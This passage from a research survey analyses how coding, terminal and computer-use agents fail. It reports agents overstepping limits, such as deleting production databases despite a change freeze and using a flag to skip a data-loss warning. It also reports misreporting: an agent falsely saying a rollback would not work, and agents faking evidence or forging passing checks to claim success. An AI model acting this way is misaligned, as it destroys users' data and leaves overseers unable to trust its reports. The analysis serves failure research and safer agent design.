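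The 100% may be partly a matter of definition, since a judge is unlikely to call a deletion unsafe if the task required it. The 77% is hard to reconcile with the method, because a keyword scan proposed the candidates. The judge may have added other actions while reading. The 54% follows partly from the annotators' rule, which counts a step as an error only if it sends the task off course. Deleting someone else's experiment doesn't send the task off course, so a benchmark of first mistakes will tend to miss this kind of harm.

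Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action. The judges decided what was irreversible by reading transcripts, and nobody tried to undo the damage. Deployment cases show that these judgments can be unreliable.

### Could the data be restored?

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building apps. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data anyway and wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, that the rollback had worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback covers database changes.

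The deletion was therefore reversible, but the agent's false statement could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it and given up on recovering the data. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was separating development databases from production ones, which hold live data. Replit's *Data recovery* page now describes a separate way to restore each.

A case from April 2026 looked worse. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It assumed the volume belonged only to the staging environment, a copy used for testing. The volume held the production database and its backups, and a single call to the hosting company,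 Railway, deleted them all. The newest remaining backup was three months old, and PocketOS began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Jacobs treated the loss as permanent, but on 27 April the founder announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported. The agent could not have recovered it itself. Before the incident, deletions through Railway's website had a 48-hour recovery window, while those through its programming interface took effect immediately, as a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. Railway has since extended the recovery window to the programming interface.

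Two other cases ended differently. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude Code erased the course site DataTalks.Club, 2.5 years of records and the snapshots its owner had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. According to Antipov's (2026) Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026, and backups restored only part of the data. We can't tell from four publicised cases how often agents destroy data for good, but in two of them recovery depended on a provider's staff, whom an agent can't count on.

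### State that drops out of reach

The DataTalks.Club deletion began when the owner forgot to upload a file that records which servers exist. Terraform, a program that creates and destroys servers from a written description, relies on this file. Without it, Claude created duplicate servers. When the owner supplied the file partway through the clean-up, Claude used it to destroy everything it listed, including the site he wanted to keep.

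Agents also lose information. When the record of a run grows too long for the model's context, the scaffold may drop old tool results or replace them with a summary. Suppose a user writes at the start that nothing in production may change before Monday, and at step 80 the scaffold condenses the record into a list of edited files and remaining tests. If the list leaves out this restriction, the agent may update the production database at step 81, which would be reasonable given what it can still see.

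An instruction can also lose its influence while still in the context. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, argue that tool results and error messages gradually crowd out the original task, until the agent pursues local goals instead. They recommend repeating the task at intervals but offer no measurements. The closest test is a set of conversation experiments by Laban and colleagues, in which repeating the user's earlier details at every turn recovered only about a fifth of GPT-4o's lost performance.

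Rahman and colleagues put only 86 of 6,967 mistakes (1.2%) in their memory and context family. About three-quarters of these were root faults, compared with 35% of mistakes in carrying out actions. Lost state may therefore be rare but likely to start new problems. But 1.2% is probably an undercount. Their terminal and software runs average around 30 steps, so most may never have filled the context window. They also classify ignoring a constraint as a planning mistake, even if the agent ignored it because it forgot. In the freeze example, annotators who judge a step by the evidence the agent had might find no mistake.

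A count of mistakes also doesn't show how much lost state lowers an agent's chance of success. Restarts could measure that. If $f$ is one fact in the record, the cost of losing it is

$L_f = V(h_t) - V(h_t \setminus f)$

where $h_t \setminus f$ is the same prefix with the fact removed from the context and the environment unchanged. The outcome test would have to check the constraint too. If it checked only whether the update worked, forgetting the freeze would appear to help.

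Agents can also lose state in the environment. An expired login is usually easy to see, and an agent that has the password can log in again. Unsaved work is harder to get back. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. They tested each combination below with two drafts and repeated each test once.

| How the page stored the draft | Reopening the address | Restoring the closed tab: Chromium, Firefox | Restoring the closed tab: Safari |
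|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Empty | Complete | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved after every change | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | First edit only | Complete | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Closing a tab can therefore be harmless or destroy the draft, and the agent may be unable to tell which. The experiment tested browsers rather than agents, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would try to restore the tab.

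### Snapshots and backups

Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable if someone saved a full copy (a snapshot) of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. The agent's action in the PocketOS case did not meet the first two conditions.

Restoring even a complete snapshot can do damage if someone has worked on the data since it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a text file, sometimes followed by a second edit from someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. They used four versions of the file for each situation.

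| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later work lost | Left for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work lost | Left for a person to decide | Left for a person to decide |

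The merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes. The same problem occurred in databases. When the agent created a table and another user added a row, deleting the table restored the original state but destroyed the user's row. In git, the standard undo command removed a colleague's later commit and left the agent's commit in place. Waghmare and Sufi constructed these cases to probe specific weaknesses, so the cases don't show how often such conflicts arise. But the longer an error goes unnoticed, the more later work a rollback is likely to erase.

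Backups also have to be stored where the action they protect against can't delete them. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends separate exports of the data for that case.

Few researchers have measured how well rollback works for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, counts 27 works on rollback among the 435 it covers and finds that none measured recovery. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces and, when a screen looks wrong, goes back to the last stable one or restores a checkpoint. The agent did this in 12.4% to 18.6% of episodes, and 69.7% to 73.1% of those resumed successfully. Some might have recovered without the mechanism, so the rates don't measure how much it helped.

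### Previews and confirmation prompts

A *dry run* shows what a command would do without doing it. Terraform's dry run is called a plan and lists what Terraform would create and destroy. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, the owner decided to review every plan and run destructive commands himself.

A preview or warning helps only if the reader knows what is at stake. Prisma, which makes database software, describes an agent that received a data-loss warning containing the name of a flag for ignoring it. The agent used the flag, and because its settings file pointed at the production database, the command deleted 87 tables. Prisma's tool now refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. The account comes from a post promoting a newer version of the product, but it is easy to see how including the flag in the warning could lead to this error.

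Asking a person has a drawback too. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on office and customer-service tasks to count how often different rules would have interrupted the agent. They also applied the rules to 29 runs in which they could identify a harmful action that planted text had led the agent to take.

| When the agent must ask | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful runs with no prompt (of 770) | Harmful actions stopped for approval (of 29) |
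|---|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 312 | 9 |
| Before any change | 1,895 | 118 | 18 |
| Before any hard-to-undo action or possible leak | 1,904 | 119 | 29 |

Asking the user before every change would interrupt 85% of the successful runs. If unsafe actions were as rare as in the audit by Rahman and colleagues, a user would see about 60 prompts for each unsafe action and might approve it out of habit. The replay can't show what users would decide, because nobody answered the prompts.

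Backups barely reduce the number of prompts. When Waghmare and Sufi let the agent skip the prompt for file changes it could restore from a saved copy, the total in ordinary runs fell from 1,904 to 1,903.

All 11 extra harmful actions that the last rule stopped involved web pages. An agent that has read private data can leak it by requesting a page, because the address can carry the data to whoever runs the site. A program that classifies actions by whether they change anything would treat the request as harmless reading, even though restoring a backup can't undo the leak.

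Other external effects can at best be compensated for. An agent can delete a sent message, but the recipient may have already read it. A refund returns a payment, perhaps minus a fee, but can't undo what happened in the meantime. *Always-On Agents* explains that an agent restored to a checkpoint from before a completed action may repeat that action, so a rollback after a payment can lead to a second payment. To prevent this, the scaffold needs a log of external actions that the rollback doesn't erase.

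## Which errors make coding and terminal agents fail?

Most failed coding and terminal runs go wrong at an ordinary step, such as a command based on a false assumption. Few fail because the agent destroyed something. Zhao and colleagues assigned a cause to the decisive error in each of their 1,184 failed terminal runs by 2025 models, based on what triggered the error rather than the symptom that ended the run. Their annotators agreed on the cause with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83.

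### What triggers the decisive error

| Group | Cause | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | False premise | The agent acts on an assumption it hasn't checked | 30.7% |
| | Neglected requirement | It ignores or forgets something the task states | 14.9% |
| | Misread output | It misinterprets a result or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | It continues despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
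| | Premature action | It acts before making a basic check | 3.7% |
| Lack of knowledge or skill (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | It doesn't know the subject, tool or interface | 24.0% |
| | Poor execution | It chooses a reasonable strategy but can't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | External blocker | Something outside the agent stops the work | 8.8% |
| | Other | | 0.6% |

The sudo run described earlier is their example of a false premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro took "sudo: not found" to mean it had no permission to write to /srv, although its second command had already created the directory there.

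The agent then tried to create the directory and call sudo in /tmp, which is normally open to every user. When the message came back, the agent concluded that it couldn't create directories there either. The directory it finally created in its home folder had the right group and access rules. The agent printed those rules as a final check and found nothing wrong.

The same printout showed the location as /root/srv/shared. /root is the administrator's home folder, so the agent was almost certainly running as the administrator all along and didn't need sudo. A short command that prints the current user's name would have shown this at step 2.

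This run could also count as misread output, since the agent misinterpreted an error message. That would change the cause but not the group. Alternatively, the model may not have known that containers often run as the administrator and leave out sudo, which would make the error a knowledge gap and move the run to the second group.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they can't solve the task. The two groups would be equal only if about two in five of the false premises were really knowledge gaps, so the order is fairly safe, but the size of the difference is not. They also count information as available if the agent could have obtained it with a command but never did, although knowing what to check is arguably a skill. They probably understate the share of failures caused by the environment, because they left out runs that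 ended abnormally, and infrastructure faults caused most of those.

Misused information is the largest group in each of the 21 pairs of model and scaffold. Its share ranges from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2. An average pair has only about 56 failed runs, so even if the true share were 58% everywhere, chance would typically spread the 21 pairs from about 45% to 70%. Chance could therefore explain the 44%, but 80% is higher than it would usually produce.

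### Why the most common errors are not the ones that start a failure

Rahman and colleagues counted every mistake in each run rather than just one. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort 6,967 mistakes from software and terminal runs into 78 types, grouped into ten families. A second model agreed with it reasonably well on the family (a kappa of 0.66) but poorly on the exact type (0.30), so only the families are reliable enough to compare.

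| Family | Example | Share of mistakes | Root faults within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Issues a command that the system rejects | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | Chooses an approach that can't work | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | Assumes something untrue about the code | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | Works in the wrong directory | 6.9% | 75% |
| Self-assessment | Recognizes trouble but doesn't change course | 4.3% | 19% |
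| Termination | Declares the task done too early | 2.7% | 62% |
| Verification | Tests the wrong thing | 2.6% | 43% |
| Perception | Carries on despite an error message | 1.5% | 51% |
| Memory and context | Drops a sub-goal it had set itself | 1.2% | 74% |
| Output | Reports a wrong value | 0.9% | 68% |

Action errors are by far the most common, but only about a third of them are root faults. The rest follow from an earlier error. Counting only the first mistake in each run changes the ranking again. The middle column below is calculated from each family's count and root share.

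| Family | All mistakes | Root faults | First mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45% | 35% | 24% |
| Reasoning and planning together | 35% | 41% | 46% |

Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a database program is installed and issues five commands that all fail. Counting every error gives one reasoning error and five action errors, yet better command syntax would not have saved the run. A wrong belief is usually labeled once, at the step where the agent commits to it, while each rejected command gets its own label. Only about 16% of the 6,967 errors are first mistakes, so the overall ranking mostly describes what agents do after they have gone wrong.

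The overall ranking also reflects terminal tasks much more than software repair, because terminal tasks account for about nine-tenths of the wrong steps. The collection has more terminal runs, and in the labelled runs that contain a mistake, terminal agents took an average of 7.5 wrong steps, compared with 2.8 for software agents.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning errors start failures and that action errors are mostly symptoms. This holds when reasoning and planning are combined, but action is the largest single source of root faults, with about 1,100 of roughly 3,160, compared with about 770 for planning and 520 for reasoning.

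Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, so a first mistake doesn't necessarily make a run fail. Bi and colleagues warn that as agents get better at repairing early mistakes, labels that mark the first one will give too much weight to minor errors. The 46% is therefore better evidence of where runs first go wrong than of what finally made them fail.

The two studies' results are compatible, but they don't confirm each other, because the studies classify errors differently and probably share many of the same runs. Zhao and colleagues classify an error by why the agent made it, while Rahman and colleagues classify it mostly by where in the agent's work it appears. If an agent edits the wrong file because it guessed the folder, Zhao and colleagues would say it acted on a false premise, and Rahman and colleagues would call this an action error.

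The mix of errors also changes during a run. Tool and environment errors, such as a missing package, fall from 14% of mistakes in the first third of a run to about 3% in the last third. Termination and verification errors appear mainly in the last third, where they make up about 6% and 4% of mistakes, respectively.

### What agents do after lock-in

In Zhao and colleagues' study, only 18% of the failed agents stopped soon after the lock-in step. The rest kept working, mostly in one of four ways. Zhao and colleagues count every step after lock-in as wasted.

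| What the agent mostly does | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Agents that repair the wrong problem or repeat themselves account for 39% of the failed runs but 68% of the wasted steps. The most common behaviour, running checks, wastes far fewer steps, but a check can pass without helping. For example, in the last command of the sudo run, the agent checked the access rules on a directory. The rules were right, but the directory was in the wrong place.

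"Wasted" is a judgement made in hindsight, so a failed repair that had a one-in-five chance of working counts as waste just as a hopeless one does. The table shows where failed agents spent their steps, but not how many steps an operator could have saved without also stopping some agents that were about to recover.

The table undercounts fabricated success because it lists only each run's main behaviour. Fabricated success appears in 26% of the failed runs, or about 308. In these runs the agent reports a result or a finished task and backs the claim with fake evidence. The agent in the GPT-5 website run, by contrast, made an honest mistake, because it believed it was working inside the repository.

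Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to a lost run, not a cause of failure. In 84% of cases it begins at or after lock-in, and the median starting point is the lock-in step itself. But their definition of lock-in would tend to produce this pattern even if fabrication caused the failure. An agent that has written a fake result has little reason to keep looking for a real one, so the fabrication may have ended its attempts. Restarting runs from just before the fabricated step would help settle this.

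A study of failed runs also misses fabrications that passed the outcome test. Rahman and colleagues found some in solved runs, including one where the agent made up a result instead of computing it. In their collection, agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended, science-style tasks where no automatic check would catch this. An operator therefore can't rely on the agent's own report, and a passing test is good evidence only if the agent could not have passed it by faking the work.

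### Do newer models fail for the same reasons?

Mechanical errors seem to matter less in newer models. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that loops of failed edits, in which the tool repeatedly rejects an agent's attempts to change a file, accounted for 23.4% of failures with GPT-4 in an older study and less than 4% with the models it tested. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test sets and GPT-5.2 classified the newer failures.

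In *LoLBench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same with models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. They tested 28 combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks. Each task gives the agent a design proposal of about 5,000 words for a large software system, and the best agents completed only 14 tasks. The researchers divided the blame for each failure among seven phases of work. Tool use accounted for the equivalent of 0 to 1.5 of the roughly 100 failures per agent.

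The largest share, 30.9 units on average, went to finding the code that needed changing, followed by editing it with 25.3. Agents usually found some of the right files and missed others. Excluding one combination that mostly timed out, human developers had also changed 65% to 80% of the existing files that agents changed, but agents changed only 37% to 65% of the files that the developers had changed. Some of the missed files may not have been necessary, because an agent with a different but valid design would also look incomplete by this measure.

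Peng and colleagues also tested the explanation by giving the agents what they seemed to lack, a list of files and a description of the interfaces, both taken from the human solution. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code then completed 34 tasks instead of 14, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 25 instead of 3, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode 17 instead of 1. This is stronger evidence about causes than counting labels, because the researchers changed what the agents were given and measured the result. Knowing where to work wasn't enough, though, since the best agent still failed 66 tasks. The description may also have helped by settling design choices that the proposal left open.

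In smaller repairs, agents more often reach the right code but write the wrong fix. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) compared 16,758 runs by GPT-5 and Qwen3 models with the reference solutions. It used a cut-off of half the relevant files or functions to decide where each failed run fell short. The table shows the results for GPT-5 in the SWE-agent scaffold. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python tasks, and PolyBench contains similar tasks in four languages.

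| Where the run fell short | SWE-bench Verified (163 failures) | PolyBench (208 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened too few of the relevant files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but missed the functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Read the functions but edited other code | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions but wrote a wrong fix | 68.1% | 31.2% |

So the main problem differs between test sets, even for the same model in the same scaffold. A ranking of problems based on SWE-bench Verified alone would make finding the code look like a minor one.

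Kim and colleagues looked more closely at 914 runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, the agent made an intermediate edit that resembled the reference solution, then overwrote or damaged it. Under a stricter comparison, 30 of the 97 had reproduced the reference changes exactly or nearly, and five of those included a patch identical to the reference. Kim and colleagues submitted the five identical patches, and all passed the tests. These five runs are a tiny share of the failures, but in them the decisive error clearly came when the agent undid a correct fix, not at the start of the run.

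In another 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits appeared in the final patch. Kim and colleagues call both these runs and the 97 "coherence collapse". The name fits these runs less well, because an agent that rightly discards three bad edits would also be counted.

Missed requirements are still a major cause of failure when the task leaves more unstated or is given in parts. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) traces each failure to a stage of the work. For most combinations of agent and model, missed requirements were the largest group, at 24.5% to 46.0% of all attempts, compared with 7.4% to 37.4% for writing the code and 5.5% to 17.8% for planning. One Codex configuration and Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved almost the same share of tasks (40.5% and 39.3%), but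 missed requirements accounted for 26.4% of attempts with the first and 40.5% with the second.

In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user reveals the requirements over several turns. GPT-5.5 labelled 287 failed runs. About a third of the labels were for bugs in the code, another third for requirements that the agent had received and then forgotten, and about 14% for misinterpretations and bad assumptions. In about 12% of cases, the simulated user had never stated the requirement, so the failure was the benchmark's fault. In the terminal study, false premises were twice as common as neglected requirements. The order may differ because agents forget a requirement from an early turn more easily than one in a single written instruction, or because the studies used different labels and models.

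Small models that a company can host itself fail most often in yet another way, by looping or exhausting their budget. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-4.7-Flash and Devstral Small in six scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classified all 1,100 failures. Loops and exhausted budgets accounted for 35.1% of them, and wrong or incomplete fixes for 32.9%. Two Claude models assigned the labels and agreed on 71% of the runs. The loop label only describes how a run ended, and the agent may have been looping because of a false assumption it made much earlier.

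The scaffold affected the results as much as the model did. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 22 tasks in SWE-agent and 63 in OpenHands, and loops and exhausted budgets made up 95% of its failures in SWE-agent and 32% in OpenHands. Each pair of model and scaffold had only one attempt per task, but a gap of 41 tasks is too large to be chance. The scaffolds also had different time and step limits. Rahman and colleagues argue that how agents fail depends on the task and its feedback, not on the scaffold. However, their scaffolds ran on different sets of tasks, while Zhao, Poskitt and Lo kept the tasks the same.

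None of these studies separates misused information from missing knowledge, so nobody has tested the terminal study's split of 58% to 33% on the newest models. The split may also depend on which tasks researchers include. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found 55 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of the agents in its data solved, and these tasks used 12.4% of the agents' total computation. Failures on those tasks are more likely to reflect missing ability. When one agent solves a task and another doesn't, the way they work is a more plausible cause. In one such case, a one-line fix in Django, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 took almost the same number of actions in the same scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and verified it. GPT-4 created files before searching for the relevant code, and failed.

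## Which errors make web and computer-use agents fail?

In studies of failed web and desktop runs, agents often repeat an action that has no effect or declare the task complete when the result is wrong. A click that misses its button usually leaves the screen unchanged, so the agent has to infer from a screenshot that nothing happened, whereas a failed terminal command usually prints an error.

### Acting through a screen

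At each step the agent receives a screenshot, sometimes with a list of the page's elements, and returns an action such as a click at given coordinates. *Grounding* means translating an intention, such as "press Save", into the right place on the screen. An agent can choose the right button and still click just beside it.

After a click, the agent has to infer from the next screenshot whether the click worked. If the screen hasn't changed, the click may have missed, the button may be inactive, or the page may still be loading. The agent should wait only if the page is still loading.

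Screens also change for reasons unrelated to the task. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of small web agents, notes that many tasks on live websites soon become invalid as time passes or the sites change. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that success on the same tasks fell by up to 51% in relative terms after a change of software version, operating system or screen resolution.

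Even cosmetic changes to the desktop can make an agent less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, dock position and time zone on OSWorld's desktop. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's barely changed.

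### One cause per failed run

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 public runs with a failing score. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld and 93 from four web benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena (business software) and AssistantBench (questions about the open web). GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled every run, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. The paper does not name which models the agents used.

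They judged that the agent had really failed in 122 runs and assigned each of those runs one cause. That cause is the earliest failure that made the run unsuccessful, even if a later symptom is more obvious.

| Tier | What the agent does | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (35.2%) | Repeats a plan and finds no alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| | Violates a requirement of the task | 18 | 14.8% |
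| | Relies on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Execution (13.9%) | Picks the wrong place or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| | Uses a tool wrongly | 6 | 4.9% |
| | Loses information from earlier steps | 2 | 1.6% |
| Verification (39.3%) | Repeats an action that changes nothing | 36 | 29.5% |
| | Stops too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| | Misses or botches a check | 4 | 3.3% |
| None of these | Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% |

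In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues conclude that verification and planning failures far outnumber execution failures, and the gap is wide enough to support this. It is much less certain that verification failures outnumber planning failures, because moving three runs from verification to planning would reverse the order. Classifying a repetitive run requires deciding whether the agent had no other plan (a planning failure) or hadn't noticed that its action did nothing (a verification failure). The two language models agreed on causes with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.41. Repetition of either kind accounts for 56 of the 122 runs (46%), regardless of how those runs are divided between the two categories.

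Xue and colleagues analysed the failures of one small agent, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that they had trained further on five applications. It worked with office programs, an email client, and software for algebra and astronomy, and had at most 25 steps per task. Judging by its success rates, it failed about 270 runs. Human reviewers assigned each failed run one root cause: limits of knowledge or planning (37.0%), premature termination (30.4%), visual grounding errors (11.9%), repeated actions with no effect (11.5%), a misunderstood task (7.0%), or something else (2.2%). Bigger models probably know these programs better, so limits of knowledge or planning may cause a smaller share of their failures.

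Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *DevicesWorld*, tested newer systems on tasks that spread across phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home. For example, an agent might read a calendar on a phone and then write a file on a desktop. The systems were four single models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus) and UFO³, a framework that uses GPT-5.5 to divide a task among several agents. Each system had 50 steps per task, and the best solved 12.5% of the tasks.

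Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by how they ended, then labeled each run by the earliest major deviation that shaped the rest of it. Their percentages are consistent with 200 tasks per system, which would mean 887 failed runs in total. The last column below gives their figures as shares of that total.

| How the run ended | Main cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ran out (41.7%) | Couldn't obtain information it needed | 18.6% |
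| | Couldn't complete an operation on the target device | 14.5% |
| | Didn't recover from an explicit error | 8.6% |
| Agent wrongly declared completion (58.3%) | Produced wrong content or a wrong device state | 26.3% |
| | Left conditions unmet on two or more devices | 15.0% |
| | Skipped a part, used the wrong device or location, or didn't confirm a save | 17.0% |

The scaffold may have caused some of these failures. All the agents except UFO³ saw the current screens and a text history of their last ten steps. If an agent read a value on a phone at step 5 and didn't write it down again, the value was no longer in its context by step 20.

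### Which slips the next screenshot corrects

An agent can easily repair a misplaced click if the next screenshot clearly conflicts with what it expected and one or two actions undo the damage. For instance, if the wrong menu opens, the agent can close it. Typing "SEA" into the address bar was a slip of this kind. The typical repair in ReInBench took only two or three steps. The slips that remain in failed runs tend to produce screenshots that are harder to interpret.

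A click beside a button and a click on an inactive button can both leave the screen unchanged, and an agent that assumes the page is loading slowly will click again. Under the rule in Dong and colleagues' audit, a missed click followed by many identical ones would probably count as a verification failure, because the agent's failure to notice the miss decided the run. The 7.4% for grounding therefore means that few failures are decided by a single misplaced click, though misplaced clicks could still be common.

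Agents also take actions that look correct but happen in the wrong place. For example, a DevicesWorld task may require a note on the second phone, but the agent writes it on the first because it was using that phone to look something up. The screenshot then shows a correctly written note. Wrong devices and locations caused 11.0% of the cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly declared a task complete, the highest share among the five systems.

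A third problem is a save that never took effect. The agent fills in a form and clicks Save, and the screen looks normal, but the file doesn't exist, which the agent would discover only by trying to open it. Unconfirmed saves and similar steps caused 19.7% of GPT-5.5's wrong declarations, again the highest share.

Agents can also fail after they receive an explicit error message. In the 8.6% of failures that followed one, the agents often changed the failed action slightly and triggered the same error or a similar one. Some used a page element number that was no longer valid. Li and colleagues caution that the repeated timeouts in this group may have come from the Android environment or its adapters.

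This evidence comes from failed runs, so it can't show how often agents fix each kind of error. Successful runs may also contain many missed clicks and unconfirmed saves that the agents later fixed.

### Stopping too early

When an agent declares a task complete, the scaffold ends the run and the checker inspects the result. An error that one more edit would have fixed therefore becomes a failure, even if the agent had steps left.

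In DevicesWorld, runs usually stopped with many steps left. If the runs that exhausted their budget used all 50 steps, the other runs of the four systems besides UFO³, including the few that passed, stopped after 12 to 14 steps on average. UFO³ could also stop because one of its parts falsely signalled that it was finished. An agent working on a single device reported that it had not created a result but still sent this signal, and the planner counted the subtask as done.

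However, an agent does not succeed just by continuing to work. GPT-5.5 ended 75.0% of its failed runs by declaring the task complete, while Qwen3.7-Plus ended 61.9% of its failed runs by running out of budget. Qwen took about 50% more steps per task but solved 9.5% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% for GPT-5.5.

An experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gives a better idea of what agents lose by stopping. When a run on OSWorld failed the check, they sent the agent a message and let it try again, up to five times. One version of the message said only that the task was not complete. In the other, a language model with information about the checker described what was wrong. The table shows average success rates.

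| Model | No retry | Told only that it failed | Told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

The bare message rescued about 16% of GPT-5's failures, 10% of Claude's and 23% of Kimi's. In those runs the agent could still solve the task once it knew that it hadn't, although five extra attempts also make a lucky success more likely. In most of the others, knowing that something was wrong was not enough. The specific message rescued two to two and a half times as many, but part of that gain came from details that the agent could not have found by checking, such as the exact setting that the checker reads.

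Simply restarting an agent that nearly always stops early won't show how much stopping early hurts its performance. Researchers have to change the agent's behaviour, as the retry message does.

### Failures that are not the agent's

In their audit, Dong and colleagues found that 23 of the 150 failing scores (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of these runs the agent had solved the task, and in seven the task was impossible. The evidence didn't settle whether another five scores were wrong. The share of wrong scores varied by annotator, from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 runs that all four labelled.

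All five scoring errors that the audit found on WebArena were correct answers that the checker rejected. In one case, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. All five errors on AssistantBench came from broken tasks. An agent looking for a restaurant there met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. The audit found no wrong scores among WorkArena's 24 runs.

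Suppose a benchmark marks an agent as solving 60 of 100 tasks, and its 40 failures break down in the same proportions as those in the audit. The agent actually solved about four of those 40 tasks, and about two were impossible, so its true success rate is about 64 out of 98, or 65%. Broken tasks distort the failure counts of strong agents most. Two impossible tasks make up 5% of an agent's failures if it fails 40 tasks, and 20% if it fails ten.

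Faulty checkers can also let bad work pass. Dong and colleagues audited only failing runs, so they can't show how often this happens. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe an OSWorld checker that could both fail good work and pass bad work. The task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the checker accepts exactly three. An agent that followed the request failed, while one that supplied three matching addresses would pass. When the researchers rewrote the request to ask for three, the agent succeeded in all three runs, up from none of three.

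Xue and colleagues compared OSWorld's rule-based checkers with CUAJudge, their language-model grader, on 1,444 runs. The two gave different results on 12.5% of the runs. Among runs by OpenAI's o3, the checkers passed only 42% of those that CUAJudge passed. Either grader can be wrong, so the comparison can't show which one inflates the score.

Wrong scores also distort counts of causes. A run that met a CAPTCHA may look like an agent stuck in a loop, and a valid solution that the checker rejects may look like a violated requirement. Screenshots help to catch these cases. GPT-5.5 recognised 14 correct solutions among the failing runs with screenshots, but only eight without them.

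### Where repeated runs of one task diverge

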